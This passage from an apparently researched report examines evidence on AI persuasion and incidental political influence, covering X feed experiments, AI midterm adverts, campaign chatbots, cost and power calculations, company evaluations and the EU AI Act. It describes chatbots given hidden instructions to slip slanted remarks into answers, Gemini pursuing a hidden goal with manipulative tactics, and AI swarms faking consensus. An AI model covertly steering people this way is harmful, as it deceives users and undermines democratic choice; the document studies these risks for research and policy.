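Social media feeds are probably the plainest case of incidental exposure. Unlike someone asking a chatbot for a book recommendation, people scrolling through a feed usually haven't asked for anything in particular, and they read many posts only because the platform's software showed them next. Two teams of researchers have run field experiments on X, formerly Twitter, in which they changed what people saw in their feeds and measured the effect on their political views.

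### Moving hostile posts up or down the feed

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested whether hostile political posts make people dislike the other party. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans installed a browser extension that passed their feed to a language model as it loaded. The model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, such as animosity towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that contained at least four.

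The experiment lasted ten days. For the first three, the extension left the feed unchanged. For the next seven, it pushed flagged posts far down the feed for some people and inserted extra flagged posts for others, while control groups kept their usual feed. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party from 0 to 100, before the experiment and the day after it ended.

People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and people who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). These effects are small, and both intervals come close to zero, but the changes in exposure were small too. Before the changes began, people viewed an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of which the model classified as hostile. The extension then cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% in one experiment and raised it by 23% in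 the other, which is very roughly 15 fewer hostile posts a day in the first and four more in the second.

About 74% of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. Anger and sadness also rose or fell by about 4 to 5 points out of 100 in short surveys inside the feed, but the survey after the experiment showed no difference in emotions. Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years of growing hostility between American parties. This comparison may overstate the two-degree change, because they did not check whether it lasted beyond the following day.

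### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Piccardi and colleagues designed their own ranking, whereas *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the one X used in 2023. At the time, users could choose between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks.

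About a quarter of participants had used the chronological feed before the experiment. Among them, switching to the algorithmic feed moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Party identification and feelings towards the two parties did not change detectably. Republicans and independents seemed to account for most of the shift, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

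Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it, probably because the algorithmic feed had changed whom they followed. It contained 20% more conservative posts than the chronological feed and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in either kind of feed. This could also explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effect when researchers turned the algorithm off. However, people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

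The 0.12 SD shift and the 0.034 SD effect of eight weeks of passing remarks in Velez and colleagues' trial are both intent-to-treat effects. The feed's effect was about three and a half times as large over a similar period. The amount of politics probably explains much of the difference, since nearly half the posts in these feeds were political, while the chatbot rarely had a chance to mention a basic income. A post can also lead someone to follow its author and see more of the same, whereas a remark in a chatbot's answer doesn't change the next answer.

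These results are the best field evidence that content people did not ask for can change their political opinions. But the exposure was not purely incidental, because around 70% of participants in the seven-week experiment used X partly to get news.

### Choosing posts and writing them

People wrote the posts in both experiments, and software only chose which ones to show. The results are therefore about choosing which posts people see, a power that belongs mainly to whoever runs the platform. X's owner can change every user's feed at once without writing any posts, and most users might not notice.

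A campaign or a foreign government can use a language model to write thousands of posts cheaply, but it still needs the platform to show them and people to stop and read them. Piccardi and colleagues avoided this problem by placing posts directly in participants' feeds. They also took those posts from other participants' feeds, so X's algorithm had already selected them for somebody. Neither experiment provides evidence that a new account posting AI-written text would get the same attention.

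Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion is missing in the real world. The argument is about messages that AI generates rather than messages it selects, and its main test is the 2026 midterm elections.

### AI-generated adverts in the midterms

Tadepalli reasons that if AI systems persuade as well outside the laboratory as inside it, campaigns with access to them should be getting visible results. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that spending on these adverts has increased more than 3,000-fold since the 2024 elections. Republican-affiliated groups accounted for about 90% of the adverts according to Deck, but about 90% of the spending according to Tadepalli.

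The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American political advertising, looked for AI adverts by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for artificial-looking images. By early September it had found at least 164 adverts, backed by almost $80 million in spending, according to its report *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The true total is probably higher. The report calls its figure an undercount, and the method finds adverts that look artificial or admit to using AI but would miss a script that a chatbot wrote for a human actor.

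Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no notice that they contained AI-generated material. Unlike with stealth persuasion in a chatbot, viewers can usually recognise a campaign advert as an attempt to persuade them, but they may be wrong about whether a candidate really said the words in it.

The adverts do not appear to have worked well. Campaigns acknowledged this, according to Tadepalli, and Republicans lost heavily. James Talarico, a Democrat who was among the candidates most often shown in deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), won the Texas Senate race. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use AI in adverts. But a candidate can win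 despite losing some votes to a deepfake, and strategists on the losing side can only guess at an advert's effect.

Ordinary political adverts also have small effects. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments that tested 49 adverts from the 2016 presidential campaign on about 34,000 people. On average, an advert changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and had no reliable effect on how people intended to vote. The effects were similarly small for attack and positive adverts, and inside and outside battleground states.

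If AI-generated adverts work about as well as other adverts, their effect on an election would be very hard to detect. They were also a small part of the campaign. The $187 million was less than 3% of total advertising spending, which had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026).

The adverts are also a poor test of the laboratory findings. The chatbots in the experiments on open argument made many factual claims and answered objections, which a short advert with artificial pictures cannot do. The advert's failure may show that synthetic images add little to a political advert, but it provides little evidence about how persuasive a chatbot is.

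### Chatbots that text voters

Some campaigns did use AI to converse with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used AI chatbots to text voters despite being "personally pretty against AI". Such chatbots work from campaign-approved material. They can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the political texting business expect the chatbots to be revolutionary, while others think AI cannot improve a limited and annoying medium.

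The most specific figures come from one campaign, which reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot. Tadepalli adds that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, 1,700 of every 100,000 targeted voters would reply, and 170 to 340 would stay for an hour or more.

The low reply rate limits what such a campaign can achieve, however persuasive its chatbot is. If everyone who replied moved by 10 points on a 100-point scale, roughly the average effect in the 2025 study of 19 models, the average shift among all targeted voters would be 0.17 points. Those who reply may also be supporters already, which would make the average shift even smaller.

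Tadepalli treats the campaign as a failure of AI persuasion, but the reply rate measures attention, not whether the people who replied changed their minds. Tadepalli also does not compare it with the rate for texts from human volunteers. An hour-long exchange with a political campaign is also remarkable. The figures support Simon's view that attention is the main obstacle, at least for overt, uninvited persuasion.

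### The polling miss

Tadepalli's most ambitious evidence that AI adverts changed few minds late in the campaign is that polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. Republicans ran most of the adverts, so they should have done better than the polls predicted if the adverts had changed many minds.

Polls underestimated Democrats in the 2026 midterms. Morris (2026) reports in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* that final House polls had Democrats ahead by about 9 points, while they were on course to win by about 14. Across House, Senate and governors' races, Democrats beat their polls by an average of 3.5 points.

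But persuasion is only one of many things that can make a result differ from the polls. Pollsters underestimated Donald Trump's support in three presidential elections, so many now adjust their samples to match how people voted last time. Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, notes a warning from October that this could backfire if many Trump voters stayed at home.

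Morris's analysis suggests that something like this happened. In Morris's own September and October poll, Democrats led by 15.2 points among respondents who said they would definitely vote, close to the final result. These respondents' 2024 votes also matched those of the people who turned out. The error came mostly from pollsters' models of who would vote, especially those that relied heavily on past voting. Morris has an interest in finding that the samples were sound, and concedes that the comparison would miss some problems, such as Trump voters who switched to the Democrats and avoided surveys.

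If Morris is right, the four-point miss is not evidence for or against persuasion. The figures for definite voters are more useful because they make a large late swing towards the party with the AI adverts unlikely, though they cannot rule out a small one. Polls have typically missed by about 2.8 points since 1998, so this comparison could not detect a half-point gain from AI adverts. It also would not detect adverts that changed minds in August, because the autumn polls would already include their effect.

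Advertising in three Senate races gives another reason for caution.

| State | Pro-Democratic share of advert spending, 12–25 October | How far polls underestimated the Democrat (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 93% | almost 10 |
| North Carolina | 84% | about 9 |
| Texas | 33% | about 9 |

The advertising shares come from the Wesleyan Media Project and the polling errors from Morris. Democrats beat the polls by about as much where Republicans paid for most of the advertising as where Democrats did. Three races are weak evidence, and the shares cover all adverts over two weeks. But the results fit a polling error shared across the country much better than one caused by advertising of any kind.

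Tadepalli's conclusion is therefore sounder than the polling argument for it. Nobody has found that AI persuasion had a large effect on the midterms, and a very large effect would have been hard to miss. The results do not rule out a smaller one.

### Fake accounts and false consensus

Coordinated fake accounts are closer to incidental exposure than campaign adverts are, because readers mistake the posts for the views of ordinary people. In 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of sockpuppets (accounts that hide who is behind them) arguing that the US should not limit exports of computer chips and that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, should be free to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that any of them changed a reader's mind, but this is only an impression. The people who run such accounts may also care more about making a position look popular to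 politicians and journalists than about persuading the public.

Evidence on foreign operations is a little firmer. OpenAI's first report on the subject, from 2024, described five covert operations that had used its models. OpenAI rated none of them above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (posts that stay within one community on one platform) to 6 (an operation that provokes a policy response or violence). Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, apparently because they were getting no replies from anyone else.

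These ratings measure how far posts spread, not whether readers believed them, although posts that hardly anyone sees cannot persuade many people. A bigger weakness is that OpenAI could rate only the operations it had caught, and the ones that best imitate ordinary users are the hardest to catch. The models of 2024 were also much less capable than today's.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, that the danger is about to grow. They worry about groups of AI agents that keep stable identities, coordinate with each other and adapt to how people respond. Such a swarm could create the impression that many independent people share an opinion. No single post would need to be persuasive, because readers would take the apparent agreement as a sign that the opinion is reasonable or normal. In Petty and Cacioppo's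 terms, the apparent number of people would be a peripheral cue. Hearing the same claim from several accounts could also make it seem truer.

The mechanism is plausible, but the article is a forecast and reports no experiment in which a swarm changed people's opinions. The operations in OpenAI's report had already tried a crude version by replying to their own posts, and it attracted no real audience. More convincing agents might do better, but they would still have to get a platform to show their posts. Piccardi and colleagues found that a few extra posts a day were enough to cool people's feelings towards the other party, but the researchers had guaranteed that those posts would appear.

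A direct test would show consenting participants the same opinion from either one apparent author or many, then ask what they think and what they believe most other people think. A false consensus could change their impression of what others think without changing their own opinion. Surveys that measure only people's own attitudes would miss this effect, even if it made people less willing to speak up or led politicians to misjudge what voters want.

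## Measuring the risk: reach multiplied by effect

How much a message could change opinion across a population depends on how many people it reaches and its average effect on them. Both figures matter because a person has to receive a political message before they can accept it, as the political scientist John Zaller explained in 1992. Most AI persuasion experiments measure only acceptance, because they pay people to receive the message.

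### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of both steps. They first ran two experiments on acceptance, with 10,417 people in total. In one, some people watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Others discussed the policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for it. Compared with people who watched an unrelated video, those who talked to the chatbot moved 0.36 points on a five-point scale and those who watched the teacher moved 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20.

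The other experiment used 30- to 60-second campaign adverts, a newer Claude model and three issues. The adverts and the chatbot raised yes/no support by almost the same amount, and the adverts had a slightly larger effect on the five-point scale.

The researchers then estimated the cost of reaching people outside a survey. For adverts, they used the price of unskippable YouTube videos. For chatbots, they ran adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to a conversation, with and without a $1 reward. They also calculated the cost of paying people on the survey site Prolific. They assumed that a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, roughly the effect that remained after five weeks in the immigration experiment.

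| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, Meta advert with no reward | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The $100 figure depends heavily on the assumption that a video advert on YouTube keeps only 1% of the effect it had in the experiment, where people had to watch it. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would survive, and the median answer was 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, because field experiments often find minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident about what persuades people. At 14%, an advert would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The chatbot's advantage disappears if adverts keep more than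 about 2% of their experimental effect.

The researchers made no such deduction for chatbots, although they acknowledge that people on Prolific engaged more readily than people recruited through Meta. They also used a price of $50 per 1,000 advert views, suggested by campaign professionals, while Google's figures were $2.70 to $8.10. The estimates therefore don't establish which method is cheaper. The researchers also count anyone whose survey answer about a policy changes as a "persuaded voter", though that person may still vote as before.

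The figures on reach are more informative. Only 73 (about 0.9%) of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert with the $1 reward wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million Americans would lead to 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 voters. If all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active users in the United States talked to the chatbot, it would persuade about 5,500 of them.

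Newer models are more persuasive. In their 2026 comparison of models, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots raised support for the same immigration policy by an average of 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advert. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by about a third. But 99% of people who see an invitation ignore it, so better arguments don't reach them.

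### When a small effect on everyone adds up to more

An AI company can reach its own users for free, but it can't make them discuss politics. It could slip remarks into ordinary answers or wait for users to have an openly persuasive conversation. The eight-week stealth trial allows a rough comparison of the two.

Suppose a chatbot has a million users. Stealth remarks raise yes/no support for a policy by 1 percentage point across all users, including those who never see a remark, a net gain of 10,000 supporters. An overt conversation raises support by 21 points among those who have one. If 2% of users have such a conversation, the gain is 4,200 supporters, and if 10% do, it is 21,000. The two methods gain the same number of supporters when about 5% of users (1/21) have an overt conversation. Below that share, stealth remarks gain more.

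The trial's main attitude scale gives a higher break-even share of about 9% (0.034 SD divided by 0.36 SD). The two figures differ because the yes/no measure uses only one of the three survey questions and counts only people who switch between supporting and not supporting the policy.

Neither figure is precise. The confidence interval for the 1-point effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the remarks may have had no net effect. If their true effect is zero, even a few overt conversations would persuade more people. If it is 3.7 points, the remarks would persuade more people than overt conversations unless more than about 18% of users had one.

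The break-even share also depends on when researchers measure opinions. If 40% of the overt effect survives for a month, as it roughly did for GPT-4o in the 2025 study of 19 models, the share rises to about 12% on the yes/no measure and 24% on the attitude scale. This assumes that the company keeps inserting remarks and that their effect holds steady.

Real use probably falls below these shares if only requests for voting advice count as opportunities for overt persuasion. In late September 2026, users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations. If each user had 65 conversations over eight weeks, the average in the stealth group, fewer than 1% of users would ask for such advice. But conversations about elections in general were about 50 times as common, so real use could exceed these shares if a company also slanted its answers to factual questions.

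Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk, since chatbots cannot force people into overt conversations. This is a fair objection to applying a 21-point effect to a whole population. But although overt persuasion has ten times the effect on attitudes, stealth persuasion isn't necessarily the smaller risk, because so few users may have overt conversations. The researchers also note that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

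### Why small effects are expensive to measure

The number of people an experiment needs rises with the square of how small the effect is. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. With two equal groups, the usual 5% significance threshold and no other information about participants, the number needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

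Here d is the effect in standard deviations (SD), 1.96 comes from the significance threshold, and 0.84 comes from the desired power. Detecting an effect of 0.36 SD requires about 120 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.034 SD, about a tenth as large, requires about 13,600 per group.

Measuring attitudes beforehand reduces these numbers. People's views on a basic income already vary widely, and those earlier differences account for most of the spread in their final answers. Researchers who know the earlier answers can use them to predict each person's final answer, then analyze only the difference between the two. The required sample is proportional to the variation that remains, so if earlier answers predict half of the variation in final answers, the experiment needs half as many people.

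The stealth trial gained much more than that from its earlier measures. Without them, a trial of about 2,570 people would have had a standard error of roughly 0.040 SD. It was 0.018 SD, which implies that the earlier measures, including six of attitudes to a basic income, removed about four-fifths of the variation. The last column below applies the same reduction to other effects.

| Effect to detect | Size (SD) | People per group, no earlier measures | People per group, with the trial's earlier measures |
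|---|---|---|---|
| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 120 | 25 |
| Slanted answers about social media | 0.168 | 560 | 115 |
| Stealth remarks, people reached | 0.068 | 3,400 | 700 |
| Stealth remarks, everyone assigned | 0.034 | 13,600 | 2,800 |

The bottom two rows show how reach affects the required sample size, which quadruples when only half of the participants receive a message.

Even with its earlier measures, the trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of this size. At the final survey, it had roughly 1,150 people in the stealth group and 1,400 in the comparison group, about half the number needed for 80% power. An identical trial would detect a true effect of 0.034 SD only about half the time with the usual two-sided test, or 60% of the time with the preregistered one-sided test, so a second trial that found no effect would not contradict the first.

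Small effects also cost far more to study. A participant in the stealth trial could earn up to about $56 over the eight weeks, so paying two groups of 13,600 people would cost up to about $1.5 million. Using earlier measures would cut this to roughly $310,000. Paying 240 people on Prolific for one conversation each would cost under $600 at the rate Chen, Kalla and colleagues paid. This helps explain why so much of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from open argument.

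### What AI companies test

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating its models' ability to persuade, although recent models had reached its "medium" risk level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The change came with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will deal with persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, quoted by Fortune (2025), suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue.

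Chen and colleagues point out that OpenAI's earlier evaluation rated the o1 model mainly on how persuasive people thought a message was. Such judgements rarely match how much a message changes attitudes, so dropping the test lost less information than it might seem.

Manipulation reappeared in May 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules. The document lists harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference, as a systemic risk. It sets risk levels for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation, where it calls the company's approach "exploratory". OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may be a better response than testing models beforehand.

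Monitoring can catch a customer who uses a model to write thousands of fake posts, but it is less likely to catch a slant in the model's ordinary answers, because no user has broken a rule. Conversation logs also don't show whether readers changed their minds.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold, which Google calls exploratory, for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and so cause severe harm. This version dates from April 2026 and is the latest listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page. The wording covers change "over the course of interactions", so it could include repeated remarks. But a shift of 0.034 SD would hardly count as substantial for any one person, even if it affected hundreds of millions of people.

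The experiments behind Google's assessments are much larger than most. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. In half of these conversations, the model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others read information cards instead.

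Afterwards, participants made choices that seemed to have real consequences, such as whether to sign a petition or give part of their bonus to a campaign group that the researchers had invented. On public policy, people who talked to Gemini changed or strengthened their views more often than people who read cards. More of them were willing to sign a petition, but they were not reliably more likely to donate. In the investment task, they were also more likely to stake bonus money on their chosen strategy. Results on health were mixed.

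Gemini used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies on public policy when instructed to and in 8.8% when not, but the two versions usually had similar effects on people. An automated count of these tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether people changed their minds.

These studies would miss most incidental influence. Every participant who talked to Gemini discussed the assigned topic, so the studies measured acceptance with reach fixed at 100%. They measured beliefs and choices straight after the conversation. The information cards also favoured one side, so the comparison shows how much more influence a slanted conversation has than slanted reading, but not how either compares with balanced information. Google DeepMind's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside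 it.

The UK AI Security Institute's best-known work on persuasion, the large debate experiments, has the same limit.

Other tests involve no human participants. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade someone on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never agreed, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Such tests can identify models that will help an extremist recruiter, but a model could refuse every such request and still slant its answers about taxes.

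Simulated users can also behave differently from real ones. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in Gemini's conversations with simulated users than in those with people. Simulations of ordinary questions, like those in Poungpeth and colleagues' audit, can show what a model tends to write, but not how often real users ask such questions or what readers make of the answers.

### Designing a better test

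The stealth trial comes closest to a proper test of incidental influence because it combined ordinary use, logged exposure and an overt comparison. A stronger trial would keep these features but change several others.

An unmodified chatbot is the right control for measuring the effect of a hidden instruction, but it may have a slant of its own. To measure that slant, researchers would need to compare it with a version whose answers people on both sides of an issue had judged to be balanced.

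A stronger trial would also include the follow-up the researchers cancelled. Surveys one and three months later would show whether the gap between the two kinds of persuasion narrows.

Behaviour is harder to include. Some weeks after using the chatbot, participants could choose between petitions for and against a policy, or divide a bonus between opposing campaigns. But yes/no choices contain little information. If half of the participants would normally sign a petition, detecting a one-percentage-point change would take about 39,000 people per group without baseline measures.

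A cheaper approach would measure reach and effect separately. An experiment would give every participant help with an ordinary task, and the answer would include either a slanted remark or a neutral sentence of the same length. With good baseline measures, an experiment with about 700 people per group could detect an effect of 0.068 SD. Researchers would then use a company's logs to estimate how many users receive such remarks, and multiply that number by the effect. The result would be less certain than that of a full field trial, because paid participants may read more carefully than ordinary users and the effects of repeated remarks may not be additive. This approach would also require logs that only the company holds.

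Audits of a chatbot's answers can detect some problems without measuring anyone's attitudes. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders who regularly send it the same questions could notice a change. In their trial, the chatbot mentioned a basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. At that rate, an auditor who ran 100 similar conversations would have about a 97% chance of seeing at least one mention. A chatbot could also mention the topic without any hidden persuasion, so the auditor would need to know how often it came up before the change.

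The auditor would also have to compare answers given to different kinds of users. The trial's chatbot argued against each person's existing view, so an audit that averaged all its answers could find little overall slant.

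## The EU ban on subliminal and manipulative AI, and the limits of disclosure

If an audit shows that a chatbot has begun to favour one side of a public question, the slant alone does not make the company's conduct illegal. The most directly relevant law is Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which bans some kinds of manipulation by AI systems. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

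### The four conditions of the ban

The ban has four conditions, as the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain, and all of them must hold:

- A company or other organisation puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
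- The technique is meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly to notice, sounds masked by other sounds, and misdirection, in which a system draws attention to some content so that people miss other content. A one-sided summary does something similar, but every word of it is visible, so it is unclear whether a slant that readers can see but don't notice counts as subliminal.

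Manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases or personal vulnerabilities, while deceptive ones present false or misleading information. The ban can apply even if the company did not intend any manipulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also points out that a model can learn manipulative techniques from its training data. But the Commission exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental", meaning a by-product of how the system works, if the company has taken suitable precautions.

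The third condition excludes minor influence from the ban. Regulators normally consider the effect on an average member of the affected group. The Commission includes effects on how people form opinions and beliefs.

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The ban does not apply to a system that is unlikely to cause significant harm, even if it uses subliminal techniques. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses such techniques to help people give up smoking.

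### A suggestion, a remark and an advert

The table applies the last three conditions to three kinds of incidental influence.

| Example | Banned technique? | Materially distorted decision? | Significant harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A writing assistant suggests a phrase that favours a road charge | Possibly, if the slant is deliberate | Doubtful, since experiments found changes in opinions but did not measure decisions | Unlikely |
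| A budgeting answer includes a sentence in favour of a basic income, on undisclosed instructions | Possibly, though the reason it gives may be true and relevant | Very doubtful, given an effect of 0.034 SD over eight weeks | Unlikely |
| A chatbot praises a product without saying that the seller paid for it | Probably, if users take the praise for independent advice | Plausible, since chatbots that hid their aim still steered many people's choice of book | Only if the purchase is costly or dangerous |

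The unmarked advert comes closest to meeting all the conditions. Under the Act, advertising is not manipulative in itself, but an advert presented as independent advice may well be deceptive. Losing savings to a fraudulent product would be a significant harm, though buying a disappointing book would not. A slanted answer about health could also meet the harm condition if it led someone to stop taking a necessary medicine.

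The Commission contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion, in which people get accurate information and know that someone is trying to influence them. A remark made on hidden instructions doesn't fit that description, but it is illegal only if it also meets the conditions on distortion and harm.

### Small effects on many people

The guidelines are ambiguous about influence that barely affects each person but reaches millions. In judging whether harm is significant, regulators may consider how many people it affects, whether it accumulates and whether it has indirect effects on society. But the Commission also writes that individual effects "should be always material and significant in each case".

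Suppose hidden adverts lead 10 million people to spend €2 more each than they need to. A regulator could point to a total loss of €20 million, and the company could reply that nobody lost more than €2. The company seems to have the better argument, because the Commission wants bans that carry high fines to be read narrowly.

Political influence fits the harm test even less well. People who come to support a policy because of a chatbot's remarks do not necessarily lose money or become ill. Any harm would be to the democratic process, and the Commission mentions such wider harms mainly as something that can add to individual harms. A court could interpret the test more broadly, because the Act refers to harm to a "group of persons" and the Commission's guidelines are non-binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes.

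El-Sayed and colleagues separate harm caused by the process of persuasion from harm caused by its outcome. On their account, covertly steering someone can wrong that person even if they end up no worse off. Article 5 requires both a bad process and a bad outcome. A law without the outcome test could cover the hidden remark about a basic income, but it would also cover much ordinary advice. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who combines sound evidence about exercise with body shaming.

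### Transparency duties and advertising law

The main disclosure duties in Article 50 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, and must label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest, according to the Maltese data protection regulator (IDPC, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The duty to label text applies particularly where no human has meaningfully reviewed it (CADE, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*).

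AI output must also carry a mark that software can read. Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add it, and can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission confirms transparency code of practice as adequate*.

These duties do little about the three examples. Chatbot users usually know that they are talking to an AI system, and a private answer is not a published text. Someone who accepts a suggested phrase has reviewed it. The rules exempt standard editing such as spelling and grammar correction, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations*. A suggestion that supplies an opinion probably goes beyond standard editing, but a machine-readable mark still would not reveal the slant to the writer.

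The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation, including manipulation of large populations, among the systemic risks that companies should assess. A test that covers effects on populations suits incidental influence better than one based on harm to individuals. In July 2026, the EU's AI Office told companies that had signed the code that monitoring after release can include studying how people use a model, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. Such monitoring could reveal how often a slanted remark reaches users. However, the code largely lets companies set their own limits for acceptable risk.

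Consumer law fits unmarked adverts better. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers practices likely to make an average consumer take a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it does not require significant harm. EU judges have held that accurate information can mislead through its presentation. The directive covers only commercial decisions, so it does not protect voters.

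The EU's rules on political advertising, which have applied since October 2025, require advertisers to identify political adverts and to explain any use of AI in targeting them. The definition of a political advert includes messages designed to influence a vote or legislation, even if an organisation produces them in-house. It might cover a chatbot's messages if the company secretly instructs it to promote a basic income during a parliamentary debate, but not latent bias, which nobody designed.

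In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce, which can include disguising an advert as independent advice. It does not cover purely political messages. Federal election law requires disclaimers on many paid political adverts, but a company that slants its own chatbot has not bought an advert in the usual sense. The First Amendment would also make a broad ban on political slant hard to defend in court.

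### Labels, warnings and training

Much of this law relies on disclosure, but telling people that AI wrote a message does not reliably make it less persuasive. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that support this. In one, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave people AI-written messages about public policies. They told some people that an AI model had written the messages, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages were about equally persuasive in all three groups.

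A warning about persuasion can work better, at least when a chatbot argues openly. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk with a chatbot that was trying to change their political views. GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy in one experiment, and Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions in the other. Before the conversation, some participants read a short notice explaining that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that models may emphasise one side of an issue.

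The warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), or about 2 points on average on a 100-point scale. Some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no detectable difference. Trust in generative AI did not fall reliably, so the warnings did not seem to make people more suspicious of AI in general.

These results may not apply to passing remarks. Participants read the notice just before a conversation about a single political topic, so they knew when to be on guard. Someone who reads the same notice when signing up for an assistant may have forgotten it by the time a remark appears in an answer about budgeting. Warnings also failed to protect people from slanted autocomplete suggestions. Every chatbot in the two experiments was meant to persuade, so the results don't show whether the notice would also make people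 resist a balanced answer.

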